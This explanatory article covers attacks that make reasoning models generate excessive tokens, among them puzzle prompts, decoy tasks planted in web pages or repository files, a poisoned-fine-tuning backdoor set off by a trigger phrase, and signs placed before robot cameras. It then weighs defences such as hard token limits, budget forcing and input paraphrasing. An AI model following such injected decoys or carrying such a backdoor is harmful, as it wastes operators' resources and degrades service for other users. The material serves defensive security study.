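# Reasoning budgets, step skipping and summarisation as defences against prompts that make AI models reason too long

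## Why can one short prompt tie up a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that generates reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The extra reasoning helps most with mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps. The model produces this reasoning as text made of tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The full sequence of reasoning tokens for one request is called the reasoning trace. Many services hide the trace from the user, but their machines still have to compute it, and somebody usually pays for it.

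The length of a model's reasoning trace varies with the input, so an attacker who finds the right input can make the model reason for thousands of tokens to no useful end. Security researchers call this an overthinking or slowdown attack. Each malicious request still counts as one request, but it may take ten or twenty times as much computation as an ordinary one. Operators can try to contain the load by limiting the reasoning, skipping steps or summarising the reasoning as it goes along. Engineers built most of these methods to reduce the computation used by ordinary requests, and savings there don't show that a method works against someone who is trying to make the trace long.

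### Reading a prompt and generating a response

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The hardware can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In the second, called decode, the model generates its response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the basic scheme, a 60-token prompt takes a single pass through the model, while a 6,000-token response takes about 6,000 passes, one after another.

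The model uses all the earlier text at each pass. To avoid a great deal of repeated computation, the serving software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the accelerator chips' memory, in what is called the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and the hardware has to read it again to generate each new one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReasoningBomb*, a study of prompts that exhaust a service, that the time per generated token therefore rises roughly in line with the total length of the context. A long trace is slow both because it has more tokens and because the later tokens take longer. Its cache also takes up memory that the server could have used for other requests, which is one way that one user's prompt can delay other users.

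A model stops generating when it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as complete, or when the response reaches a maximum length set by the operator. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) centres its account of the attack on this rule, because anything that delays the token prolongs the request, up to the maximum length.

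### What one request costs

For a first estimate, Liu and colleagues use a linear cost model:

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out)

Here C is the provider's cost for one request. L_in is the number of tokens in the prompt, L_rp the number of reasoning tokens and L_out the number in the final answer. κ (kappa) is the average cost of processing one token, including computation, memory and energy.

Suppose the price κ is $10 per million tokens, a figure invented for this example. An ordinary request with 60 prompt tokens, 800 reasoning tokens and 140 answer tokens uses 1,000 tokens and costs one cent. An attacker then sends a different 60-token prompt that leads to 18,800 reasoning tokens and another 140-token answer. Only the number of reasoning tokens, L_rp, has changed, but the request now uses 19,000 tokens and costs 19 cents.

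Amplification is the average number of tokens a model generates under attack divided by the average for comparable ordinary requests. In the example, it is 18,940 divided by 940, or about 20.

The linear model probably understates the damage from very long traces. One of the leading terms that Liu and colleagues give for the decode phase grows as n²d, where n is the number of generated tokens (L_rp + L_out) and d is the width of the model's internal vectors. The term is quadratic in n because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Doubling the trace therefore roughly quadruples this part of the work, while the linear model's estimate only doubles.

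### Who feels it and who pays

The mildest result is a slow response, where the answer arrives later than usual. A denial-of-service attack makes a service too slow or unavailable for its users. Long requests do this only if they take up enough shared hardware to delay other people's requests. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker leaves the system running but drives up the victim's bill, as Akamai's *Denial of Wallet Attacks* explains. An answer failure is a request that ends without a usable final answer, for example because the reasoning used up the whole limit. Setting a low limit caps the cost of every request but may turn some slow responses into answer failures.

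Who pays for the extra reasoning depends on how the model is priced. Under a flat subscription such as ChatGPT Plus, the user pays the same fee however long the model reasons, so the provider absorbs nearly all of the extra cost. An attacker can multiply that cost by using several accounts. Under per-token billing, the customer pays, and the customer is often a business that has built a product on someone else's model. Anyone who can type into that company's support chatbot can then increase its bill, including charges for hidden reasoning that nobody at the company reads.

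OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies all this as "unbounded consumption", meaning that an application lacks proper controls on the resources it uses. The category rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to sixth in 2026, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. It covers more than long reasoning. In one of OWASP's examples, a conversation's accumulated context raises the cost of a turn from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, and no single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit.

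### Three routes to a long trace

The most direct attack is to send the model the prompt oneself. ReasoningBomb trains one model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason at great length. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all since superseded. With puzzles from its strongest version, the models generated an average of 18,759 tokens per request. The same models averaged 1,158 tokens on short factual questions and 4,267 on a set of trickier everyday reasoning questions, so the puzzles increased output about 16 times or 4.4 times, depending on which set is the baseline. The paper's summary figure of six to seven times corresponds to using the average of the two sets.

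The attack's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens and Claude 4.5 averaged 24,701. Another version of the attack made Nemotron-3, an open model from Nvidia, produce an average of 32,530 tokens, close to the maximum length. Of these, 32,506 were reasoning, which left an average of 24 tokens for an answer, so many of those requests probably ended in answer failure.

A much larger number from the same work, 286.7, is the ratio of generated tokens to prompt tokens. It measures how little an attacker has to type, not how the attack compares with ordinary use. Genuine problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, drew 11,926 tokens from the same ten models, only 1.57 times fewer than the attack. The attack is therefore hard to defend against, because a limit strict enough to stop the puzzles will also interrupt work on legitimate mathematics problems. Detectors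 flagged few of the prompts, and in a server simulation a small share of them roughly halved the throughput left for ordinary users.

An attacker can also tie up a model without prompting it directly. The OverThink attack, introduced in 2025 and extended by its developers in 2026, plants a decoy task in material the model will read for a user, such as a web page or a file in a code repository. When the user asks an innocent question, the model works through the decoy as well and usually returns an answer that looks normal. Because the request comes from the user's account, blocking that account would punish the victim.

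OverThink reports separate results for question answering and for coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write and run code. On question answering, the largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. In coding agents, reasoning tokens rose by a factor of about 4 in OpenAI's Codex, 1.1 to 2.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 10 to 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 17 for coding agents, but 12.7 is the safer figure because it is the highest in both the results table and the conclusion. The finished code passed all its tests in every case.

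Ratios like these depend heavily on how little the model had to do before the attack:

| Test | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, under attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink, o1 on SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| OverThink, o1 on FreshQA (questions on current facts) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| OverThink, OpenCode with a planted instruction file | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 |
| ReasoningBomb against short factual questions | 1,158 | 18,759 | 16 |
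| ReasoningBomb against trickier questions | 4,267 | 18,759 | 4.4 |

The OverThink rows count reasoning tokens, while the ReasoningBomb rows count all the tokens the model generated. Even so, the row with the lowest amplification adds about twice as many tokens as the row with the highest. The ratio shows a user or budget holder how abnormal a request is, but the load on a server depends on the absolute number of tokens.

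The third route is to tamper with the model's training. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first attack to implant overthinking in this way. The attack assumes that the attacker can alter part of the data used to fine-tune a model. The altered examples pair a particular trigger phrase with an extremely long-winded reasoning trace. After fine-tuning, the model behaves more or less normally until a request contains the phrase. A company could end up with such a model by downloading a poisoned dataset or by hiring an untrustworthy contractor to do the fine-tuning.

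With the trigger present, traces grew 7.1 to 17.6 times longer on MATH-500, which contains competition-style mathematics problems, and 30 to 64 times longer on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Liu and colleagues' claim that the attack leaves answers intact holds up fairly well for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but not for several smaller ones. In the runs with longer templates, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 82% for the smallest model and by 86% for one with 7 billion parameters, drops too large for the attack to be considered covert. The attack also needed a good deal of access. The lowest share of poisoned data tested was 10%, which was enough to trigger long traces reliably.

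None of the three attacks works everywhere. In the OverThink paper's question-answering set-up, ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning tokens only from about 920 to 1,100. In the BadThink experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model, OverThink doubled the normal trace length in only 20% of runs, against 94% for BadThink. Researchers have an interest in their rivals' attacks doing badly, so these comparisons deserve some caution. They suggest that an attack developed for one model and one channel may lose most of its effect with another model or channel.

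### When seconds matter more than money

Han and colleagues applied the same idea to robots that use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to decide what to do next. These models read any writing that the camera picks up. An attacker with no account or access to the software can therefore place a legible sign in the camera's view, worded to make the model reason about competing demands before it answers.

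In one of the study's examples, a sign with irrelevant text led to a response of 115 tokens after 8.2 seconds. With the attack text the model generated 714 tokens and took 47.7 seconds. At the invented price used above, the extra 599 tokens would cost about 0.6 cents. No accountant would notice, but a vehicle waiting for a decision on whether to brake has lost another 40 seconds. (Eight seconds is already too long for that purpose, so the example says more about relative delay than about any car on the road.)

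In the main test, on 3,000 road images, the largest slowdown was 6.96 times, on Gemma3-27B-it. The researchers had also used that model to develop the signs, so the result shows what an attacker can do with close knowledge of the target. On the two models that played no part in the development, the slowdown ranged from 1.15 to 3.11 times. A printed sign in front of a real camera slowed one of those two models by 4.74 times and the other by 2.06 times. The camera sat on a small robotic vehicle in an office, and the vehicle never moved, according to Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up*. The experiment shows that a sign can delay a model through a real camera, but any claim that the delay would cause a crash is an inference.

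### What has happened outside laboratories

There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately done this to a live service. In July 2026 the security company Bitsight, which calls the technique "token torching", had not seen a confirmed case, according to IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*. One of its researchers had found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which people discussed the technique or claimed to have used it, but none included proof. Another security company, Forcepoint, simulated a related attack in which a poisoned source kept sending an AI agent after new subtopics. The agent made 500 tool calls, while an agent with proper limits made one. Forcepoint had not seen a real case of that attack either.

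Attackers also run up large AI bills by other means. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* summarises a 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike on "LLMjacking", the use of a victim's AI account through stolen credentials. In a case from May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before being throttled. CrowdStrike also tracks "cost harvesting", in which the intruder drives up usage on purpose to cause financial harm. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) gives more recent figures from Google and its incident-response arm, Mandiant. In some cases victims were billed over $100,000 in a single day, and bills reached up to $1 million before the attackers lost access.

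These incidents show that denial of wallet is real, but they are a different attack. The thief relies on stolen keys and a high volume of requests, each of which may be ordinary. Shorter reasoning would reduce the bill without stopping the theft. The thief also gains access that resellers can sell by subscription, whereas someone who makes a model overthink gains nothing. That may partly explain why there are no confirmed cases of overthinking attacks. Such attacks may also have gone unrecognised, because the requests look harmless and a provider that charges flat subscriptions might see only a busier day than usual.

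Runaway costs do not require an attacker. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Mandiant case in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, which also disrupted live business transactions. A filter for malicious prompts would not have helped, but a limit that applies regardless of intent would have.

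### Three ways to contain the load

Limiting the reasoning means setting a reasoning-token budget for each request, either as a maximum that the serving software enforces or as a target that the model may overshoot. Step skipping omits reasoning steps or tokens that a method classifies as unnecessary. Mid-generation summarisation replaces the earlier reasoning with a short summary, and the model continues from there. This shrinks the context that the model has to process but cannot recover the computation already used to generate the earlier tokens.

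## How are reasoning budgets set and enforced?

A hard reasoning budget is a limit that the serving software enforces. An operator sets a soft budget through the prompt or training, and the model may overshoot it. A soft budget that usually works is good enough for lowering the average bill, but an attacker will look for the requests on which it fails.

Some methods offer a statistical guarantee on the rate of wrong answers, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many tokens an attacker can make the model generate.

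### Hard limits

The serving software runs the model once for each new token, so it can keep a count and stop when the count reaches the limit. No wording in the prompt can change this. If B is the maximum number of tokens that the model may generate for one request, the linear cost model gives a ceiling:

C ≤ κ(L_in + B)

At the invented price of $10 per million tokens, a request with a 60-token prompt and a 10,000-token limit costs at most about 10 cents. Without the limit, the 19,000-token attack request cost 19 cents. The limit applies to each request separately, so an attacker can still double the total cost by sending twice as many requests. A customer's own software can do the same if it automatically retries every failed request.

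The effect of a limit also depends on which tokens the software counts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes caps on the work entering an expensive stage from caps on the results leaving it. For a reasoning model, a maximum length for the visible answer caps only the results. The model could generate 30,000 hidden reasoning tokens and then a 50-token answer without exceeding that maximum. To protect the hardware, a limit has to include the reasoning tokens and take effect while the model is generating them.

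Hard limits also work when the model is no longer reasoning usefully, because they depend only on the token count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish overthinking, where the model stays on the task and can still stop normally, from "unbounded drift", where it may fall into a repetitive loop and never finish. An instruction to be brief is unlikely to help once a model is looping.

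### What happens when the reasoning reaches the limit

The crudest way to enforce a budget is to stop generation at the limit and return whatever the model has produced. If the reasoning and the answer share one limit and the model is still reasoning when it runs out, it never gives an answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERTHINK* that users who run out of tokens may pay for an incomplete or empty response.

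A second option is to force the reasoning to end, which researchers call budget forcing, a term from the s1 paper of 2025. The server interrupts the model, adds the marker that normally closes the reasoning, and often adds the first words of an answer. Since a language model generates a likely continuation of the text so far, an opening such as "Final Answer:" tends to produce an answer. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for mathematics, adding a "Final Answer" heading and the opening of the box in which the model has been told to put its result.

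The inserted marker is only text in the model's context. It makes an answer more likely, but the model can keep reasoning after it, in the space meant for the answer. The server therefore still needs a hard limit on the length of the output after the marker.

Forcing also has to happen before the total token limit is reached, or there will be no room left for an answer. The server can reserve tokens for the answer by giving it a separate limit from the reasoning. With a total of 10,000 tokens, for example, the server might allow 9,500 for reasoning and keep 500 for the answer.

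An example from Kumar and colleagues' work shows the difference. A user asks what year the first human landed on Mars, and the application supplies an encyclopedia article as background. With the clean article, the model used 384 tokens. The attackers then put a decoy at the top of the article, a long calculation with an instruction to solve it before answering anything else. The count rose to 10,624. Suppose that these are all reasoning tokens and that the answer takes another 100:

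| Rule | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,624 | 100 | Answer |
| Shared limit of 10,000, output cut off | 10,000 | 0 | Answer failure |
| Shared limit of 10,000, end forced at the last token | 10,000 | 0 | Answer failure |
| 9,500 for reasoning and 500 for the answer, end forced | 9,500 | 100 | Probably an answer |

The last row reads "probably" because the model may have spent all 9,500 tokens on the decoy. Even then, it can still answer an easy question about Mars from the article. If the question itself needed several thousand tokens of reasoning, the forced answer might be little better than a guess.

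Reserving tokens for the answer lets the model finish its response but barely reduces the server's workload. The request in the last row uses 9,600 tokens, only about 10% fewer than with no limit and 25 times the ordinary 384. A subtler decoy in the same example, written to blend in with the article, used 5,888 tokens, which is 15 times the ordinary number but still below a limit of 10,000.

No single token limit suits every request, because a genuine mathematics problem can need as many tokens as an attack uses. Operators can do better by setting a limit for each product, since a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries does not need as high a limit as a mathematics tutor.

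### Stopping with a statistical guarantee

Conformal Thinking, by Wang and colleagues, calculates the confidence thresholds for stopping early from the error rate that an operator is willing to accept. Many methods for stopping early use a confidence threshold, but the right threshold varies with the model, the task and how the system measures confidence. The same value, such as 0.9, may therefore lead to more errors in one system than in another.

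During generation, the system checks the model's confidence after each paragraph of reasoning. It adds the forced opening of an answer and measures how certain the model is about what follows. One measure is the average log-probability of the tokens in a trial answer. Another is the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possibilities. The system stops at the first step t where

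s_t ≥ λ₊ or s_t ≤ λ₋(t)

Here s_t is the confidence score after smoothing. Above the upper threshold, λ₊, the model is confident enough to answer. Below the lower threshold, λ₋, the question looks hopeless and the system gives up. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens:

λ₋(t) = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω_t − sB)))

Here ω_t is the number of tokens used so far and B is the maximum budget. The curve rises from l towards u, with s setting where in the budget it rises and c setting how steeply. The model therefore needs more confidence to keep reasoning as it uses more of its budget. On a question that it can solve, its confidence should stay above the curve and cross the upper threshold. If its confidence fluctuates without rising, the curve overtakes it and the run ends.

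Stopping can go wrong in two ways. The system may stop at the upper threshold with a wrong answer, or it may give up on a question that the model would have solved. For each kind of error, calibration works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and record the model's confidence and its trial answers throughout its reasoning.
2. For each candidate threshold, calculate the average error it would have caused on those questions.
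3. Add a safety margin, √(ln(1/δ)/2n), because a small sample can make a bad threshold look good.
4. Keep the thresholds whose error plus margin is no more than the acceptable rate, ε. Of these, choose the one that wastes the least reasoning.

The result is a guarantee of the form

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the true average error on future questions and δ is the chance that the sample was misleading. The safety margin can be large. With 50 questions and δ set at 0.1, it is about 0.15. To promise an error rate of at most 20%, the operator would need a threshold that caused errors on fewer than 5% of the sample. With 1,000 questions the margin falls to about 0.03.

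In the main test, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,011 AIME questions. They calibrated on 50 questions, tested on the rest and repeated this with 40 random splits. The error stayed below the chosen rate with the safety margin, but exceeded it in many individual splits without the margin. The lower threshold saved the most tokens when at least half the questions were too hard for the model, because a system with only an upper threshold let the model continue to the maximum on many of those questions.

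The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The error has to consistently rise or consistently fall as the threshold increases. The lower threshold has to remove at least as large a share of wrong answers as of right ones, or the upper threshold's guarantee can fail. The margin in step 3 also applies to a single threshold chosen in advance, whereas the system searches through many. Wang and colleagues mention that a wider margin would allow for this search, but they used the simpler margin in their experiments, so the guarantee does not fully explain their good test results.

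The most important assumption for security is that future requests resemble the calibration questions. Wang and colleagues tested some mild violations of this assumption. Thresholds calibrated on mathematics still kept errors below the target on science questions, and vice versa. Thresholds calibrated on short reasoning were worse at controlling premature stopping when tested on long reasoning. The researchers did not test hostile prompts, which aim to make reasoning unusually long.

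The lower threshold might help against a decoy that leaves the model unsure of its answer. But a puzzle on which confidence climbed slowly, just ahead of the schedule, could keep the model reasoning until it reached B. The guarantee could still hold, because it limits wrong answers, not the length of the reasoning. OverThink mostly leaves the final answer correct, so a successful attack could also count as a success for the stopping rule. For protection against load, an operator can rely only on Conformal Thinking's maximum budget, which is an ordinary hard limit.

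A model forced to answer when its budget runs out may guess. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) introduces Tail-CRC, a related method that controls how often users see a wrong answer. It takes one run under a hard budget and uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to submit or withhold the answer. It decides after the model has generated the tokens, so it doesn't save computation.

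### Asking for a shorter trace

The weakest control is to put the budget in the prompt. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TALE, in which the model first estimates the minimum number of tokens it needs for a complete and accurate answer. A second prompt then repeats the question and tells the model to think step by step within that number. No software checks whether the model stays within it.

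Models often exceed a token budget written into the prompt. On one school-level word problem, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens with no budget. With a budget of 50 it used 86, which was over the limit but still a large reduction. With a budget of 10 it used 157, nearly twice as many as with the budget of 50. Han, Wang and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and suggest that the model ignores a target it cannot meet and goes back to longer reasoning. An operator who responds to an attack by repeatedly lowering the budget in the prompt could therefore increase token use.

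Across six sets of ordinary mathematics questions, TALE cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 to 149 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.75% to 81.03%. The cost fell by 59%, less than the output did, because prompts are also billed. A second version of TALE trains the model to prefer shorter reasoning, so the prompt doesn't need to state a token budget.

Only one of the models in these tests, OpenAI's older o3-mini, was a reasoning model in the current sense. On college-level mathematics, TALE reduced its output from 1,164 tokens to 678 and left accuracy almost unchanged. When a prompt asked for a direct answer without any reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied and averaged 5 tokens, but o3-mini averaged 602, which shows that telling a reasoning model not to reason does not switch off its reasoning.

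Concise Chain of Thought is an even simpler method. In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to think step by step and be concise, and showed them one worked example with a short solution. They compared this with a standard prompt and a wordier example on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Responses were 48.7% shorter on average, with no statistically significant change in overall accuracy, but GPT-3.5's accuracy on mathematics fell by 27.69%. The instruction sets no numerical limit, so operators can't use it to plan capacity.

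Both studies tested models on ordinary questions that weren't designed to prolong reasoning. In an attack, the model would see both the request for brevity and the attacker's text, which may ask for exhaustive working. Neither study shows which instruction the model would follow.

### Effort settings

Model providers also offer control over reasoning as a product feature. OpenAI's interface, for instance, lets a developer choose a level of reasoning effort, such as "low", which changes how much the model tends to reason. This is a soft budget unless the server also stops the model at a stated number of tokens. A provider can use the word "budget" for a soft budget or an enforced limit, so developers need to check whether the documentation gives a maximum that the software enforces, and whether that maximum includes hidden reasoning.

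Kumar and colleagues tested the effort setting on o1 with OverThink's general-purpose decoy, the kind that an attacker can paste into any document:

| Effort | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Reasoning tokens, under attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6 |

Choosing low effort instead of high roughly halved the number of tokens used under attack. It did not reduce the amplification, because low effort also shortened the ordinary traces. A low-effort request under attack still used about six times as many reasoning tokens as an ordinary high-effort request. An operator who planned capacity from ordinary token counts would have greatly underestimated the load under attack at every effort level.

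o1 is old by now, and providers may have changed how effort settings work. Newer models do not seem to resist the decoys better on their own, though. In a comparison across generations, Kumar and colleagues found that reasoning under attack rose from 1,710 tokens in Claude 3.7 to about 3,900 in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. OpenAI's models went from 2,180 tokens in o3-mini to about 3,600 in GPT-5.

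### When a harder-looking request gets more reasoning

A single limit for every request wastes money on easy questions or cuts off hard ones. A dynamic budget is meant to avoid both by changing the allowance with the request, the state of the reasoning or the load on the service. TALE adjusts its target to the question, and Conformal Thinking uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. An attacker can exploit a budget that grows with apparent difficulty by making a request look hard.

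Suppose a service allows 1,000 reasoning tokens for requests that look easy and 20,000 for those that look hard. If 95% of ordinary requests look easy, their average allowance is 1,950 tokens. An attacker who makes every request look hard gets 20,000 each time, about ten times that average.

The attacker would get no more tokens than under a flat limit of 20,000, so the dynamic budget has not raised the maximum. The danger is that a company that buys hardware for an average of 1,950 tokens has much less spare capacity when requests that need long reasoning arrive. Gu and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks that adapt their computation to the input. These networks use less computation on average than their configured maximum, but an attacker can remove that saving by choosing inputs that make them do more computation.

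An attacker may not need a request that looks hard to a person. When Kumar and colleagues compared possible decoys on o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers attribute this to Sudoku's many small steps, which a model can check and redo. A system that judged difficulty as people do would give the larger allowance to the olympiad problem. The Sudoku's smaller allowance would contain the attack if it were a hard limit, but the model could run far past it if it were a soft budget.

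Kumar and colleagues note that an attacker could manipulate what a model reads to make the system choose a higher effort level. They suggest, but did not test, setting the budget from trusted text only, such as the user's own question, in a way similar to TALE. If the budget is a hard limit, this should help against a decoy in a web page, because the page would no longer affect the budget. It would not help against ReasoningBomb, where the attacker writes the question.

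Even with honest users, the question alone can be a poor guide to how much reasoning a task needs. One benchmark in the OverThink study contains murder mysteries hundreds of words long, followed by little more than the question of who the murderer is. Nearly all the difficulty is in the story, just as the difficulty of fixing a bug in a large repository is nearly all in the code. An estimator that ignores the untrusted material will sometimes set the allowance too low for legitimate work, but if it reads the material, whoever wrote it can influence the allowance.

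### Removing the decoy before the model reasons

Kumar and colleagues tested defences that act on the incoming text rather than the reasoning budget. They placed decoys in material from MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries. Without an attack, the model used an average of 540 reasoning tokens and got 60% of the questions right. With the general-purpose decoy and no defence, it used an average of 3,710.

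Three commercial or open-source guardrails, which scan prompts for known kinds of attack, flagged nothing. The decoys contain no forbidden request or strange string of characters, so these tools had little to detect.

The researchers also had GPT-4o filter out material irrelevant to the question. This failed against the general-purpose decoy, where the model still used 3,030 reasoning tokens and got no answers right. Against decoys written to blend in with the text, filtering cut reasoning to 450 tokens, below the ordinary level. Accuracy also fell, to 30% in the paper's results table but 40% in its discussion. It is hard to remove a decoy that is mixed in with the facts without losing some of the facts too.

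Paraphrasing the material worked better. With the general-purpose decoy, the model used 250 reasoning tokens and got 50% of the questions right. With the blended decoys, it used 820 tokens, 1.5 times the ordinary number, and got 40% right. Paraphrasing removed most of the extra reasoning caused by the general-purpose decoy, though it lowered accuracy somewhat, so Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences are largely ineffective seems too harsh for this method. The table gives no undefended result for the blended decoys, so we can't tell how much either method reduced their effect. Filtering or paraphrasing with a language model also means processing all the outside material an extra time for every user, even those nobody is attacking.

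## How much service do token limits preserve during an attack?

A hard token limit restricts how much computation one request can use. Whether other users still get a usable service depends on how much of the hardware the malicious requests take up in total.

### The attacker's share of the computation

Suppose that a share p of all requests is malicious, and that each malicious request uses A times as many tokens as an ordinary one. Count the cost of an ordinary request as one unit. Out of every 100 requests, the attacker's cost 100pA units and the ordinary ones cost 100(1 − p), so the attacker's share of the computation is

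pA / (pA + 1 − p)

If 10% of requests are malicious, the formula gives:

| Amplification (A) | Attacker's share | Left for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |

On a server with no spare capacity, the last column is also the percentage of ordinary throughput that remains during the attack. A half-idle server could handle some of the extra work before throughput fell.

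The same attack does more damage to a service that normally handles easier questions. If an attacker sent 10% of the requests and matched the amplification ReasoningBomb's puzzles achieved relative to each kind of traffic, the attack would take about 64% of the computation from a service that answers short factual questions, 33% from one that handles trickier questions and 15% from one that solves competition mathematics.

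A token limit helps by reducing A. If ordinary requests average m tokens and the limit is B, then A cannot exceed B/m. If an attacker sends 10% of the requests, keeping their share of the computation below a quarter requires A to be below 3, so the limit has to be less than three times the ordinary average. The short factual questions averaged 1,158 tokens, so their limit would be about 3,500. A typical AIME problem takes nearly 12,000 tokens, so that limit would stop the model long before it had finished.

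The formula counts every token equally, although tokens late in a long trace take longer to generate. Suppose the time per token has doubled by the time the context reaches 16,000 tokens. A 16,000-token response would then take about 23 times as long as a 1,000-token one, rather than 16 times, and the attacker's share would rise from 64% to 72%. The formula also leaves out the memory that a long request uses.

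### ReasoningBomb's server simulation

Liu and colleagues simulated this situation with one copy of a model running on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The server handles requests in the order in which they arrive. For ordinary traffic they used 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and they replaced up to 10% of these with ReasoningBomb puzzles. They repeated the simulation with four limits on the length of a response:

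| Limit (tokens) | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack | Ordinary requests per minute, 10% malicious | Change | Attacker's share of compute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.65 | 6.90 | −28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,192 | 8.69 | 5.73 | −34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.89 | 4.36 | −44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,768 | 8.52 | 4.28 | −49.8% | 64.3% |

With the highest limit, the attacker took 64.3% of the compute time and roughly halved ordinary throughput. Cutting the limit to 16,384 tokens made almost no difference to throughput under attack. Cutting it to 4,096 raised throughput by about 60%, from 4.28 to 6.90 requests per minute, but the service still lost more than a quarter of its normal capacity.

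By the formula, the shares in the last column correspond to malicious requests that took 3.4, 6.8, 12 and 16 times as long as ordinary ones. The top figure agrees well with the 16-fold amplification the researchers measured in tokens. The throughput figures fit less well. An attacker who takes 64.3% of a fully busy server should leave ordinary users with 36% of their normal throughput, but the simulation left them with 50%, possibly because the replaced questions were slower than average. The description of the server is also inconsistent. In the main text, each request occupies all eight chips, while the caption to the full results describes a pool of eight workers.

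The samples were also small, with only ten malicious prompts. The finding that 1% malicious traffic took 20.7% of the compute time at the highest limit therefore probably rests on a single puzzle among 100 requests. Without any attack, throughput was higher with a limit of 32,768 tokens than with 16,384, which a looser limit alone could not cause. The overall pattern is believable, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

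SimpleQA traffic also makes a low limit look good, because a 4,096-token limit interrupts few answers to short factual questions. Liu and colleagues note that limits this low would cut off legitimate long reasoning, and that providers often set limits of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason. Their simulation did not measure how the low limits would affect users with harder questions.

### Waiting in the queue

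Throughput measures only part of the service, because a server can complete every request and still keep its users waiting. Gu and colleagues argue that whether extra computation causes a system failure depends on the amplification itself and on factors such as spare capacity, existing caps and whether delays build up in a queue.

A standard result from queueing theory shows how quickly delays can build up. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, apply it to a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. The average wait before the server starts on a request is

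E[W] = λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

Here λ is the average number of requests arriving per second, E[S] is the average processing time per request, and E[S²] is the average of its square. Squaring gives the longest requests disproportionate weight. The formula holds only while λE[S], the fraction of time the server is busy, stays below 1. Above that, the queue keeps growing.

Take a server that receives 0.3 requests per second, each of which takes one second. If 10% of the requests are malicious and take longer, the formula gives:

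| Time per malicious request | Server busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (no attack) | 30% | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 39% | 0.6 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 75% | 15.9 seconds |

In the last row, the server still has a quarter of its time free and completes every request, but a user with a one-second question waits 16 seconds on average. A limit that cuts the malicious requests from 16 seconds to 4 reduces the average wait by a factor of about 26, even though it only halves the attacker's share of the computation. If 0.5 requests arrived per second, the server could keep up only with the limit, because all requests together would need 125% of its time without it and 65% with it. Real servers usually process several requests at once, so the exact waits would differ.

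The best argument for a hard limit is that it can preserve response times much better than you would expect from the compute shares, provided the service has spare capacity when the attack begins. Ozbas and Bastopcu cite an earlier queueing study that found a similar result for ordinary traffic, where a maximum output length greatly reduced delays for everyone while affecting only a small fraction of long responses.

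### Budgets that depend on the load

Ozbas and Bastopcu use the formula to give each type of task its own reasoning budget. They choose the budgets that maximise average accuracy minus a penalty for the time users spend waiting and being served. Accuracy gains shrink as reasoning gets longer, while each extra token delays everyone in the queue, and does so more when the server is busier. A busy server should therefore allow less reasoning than a quiet one.

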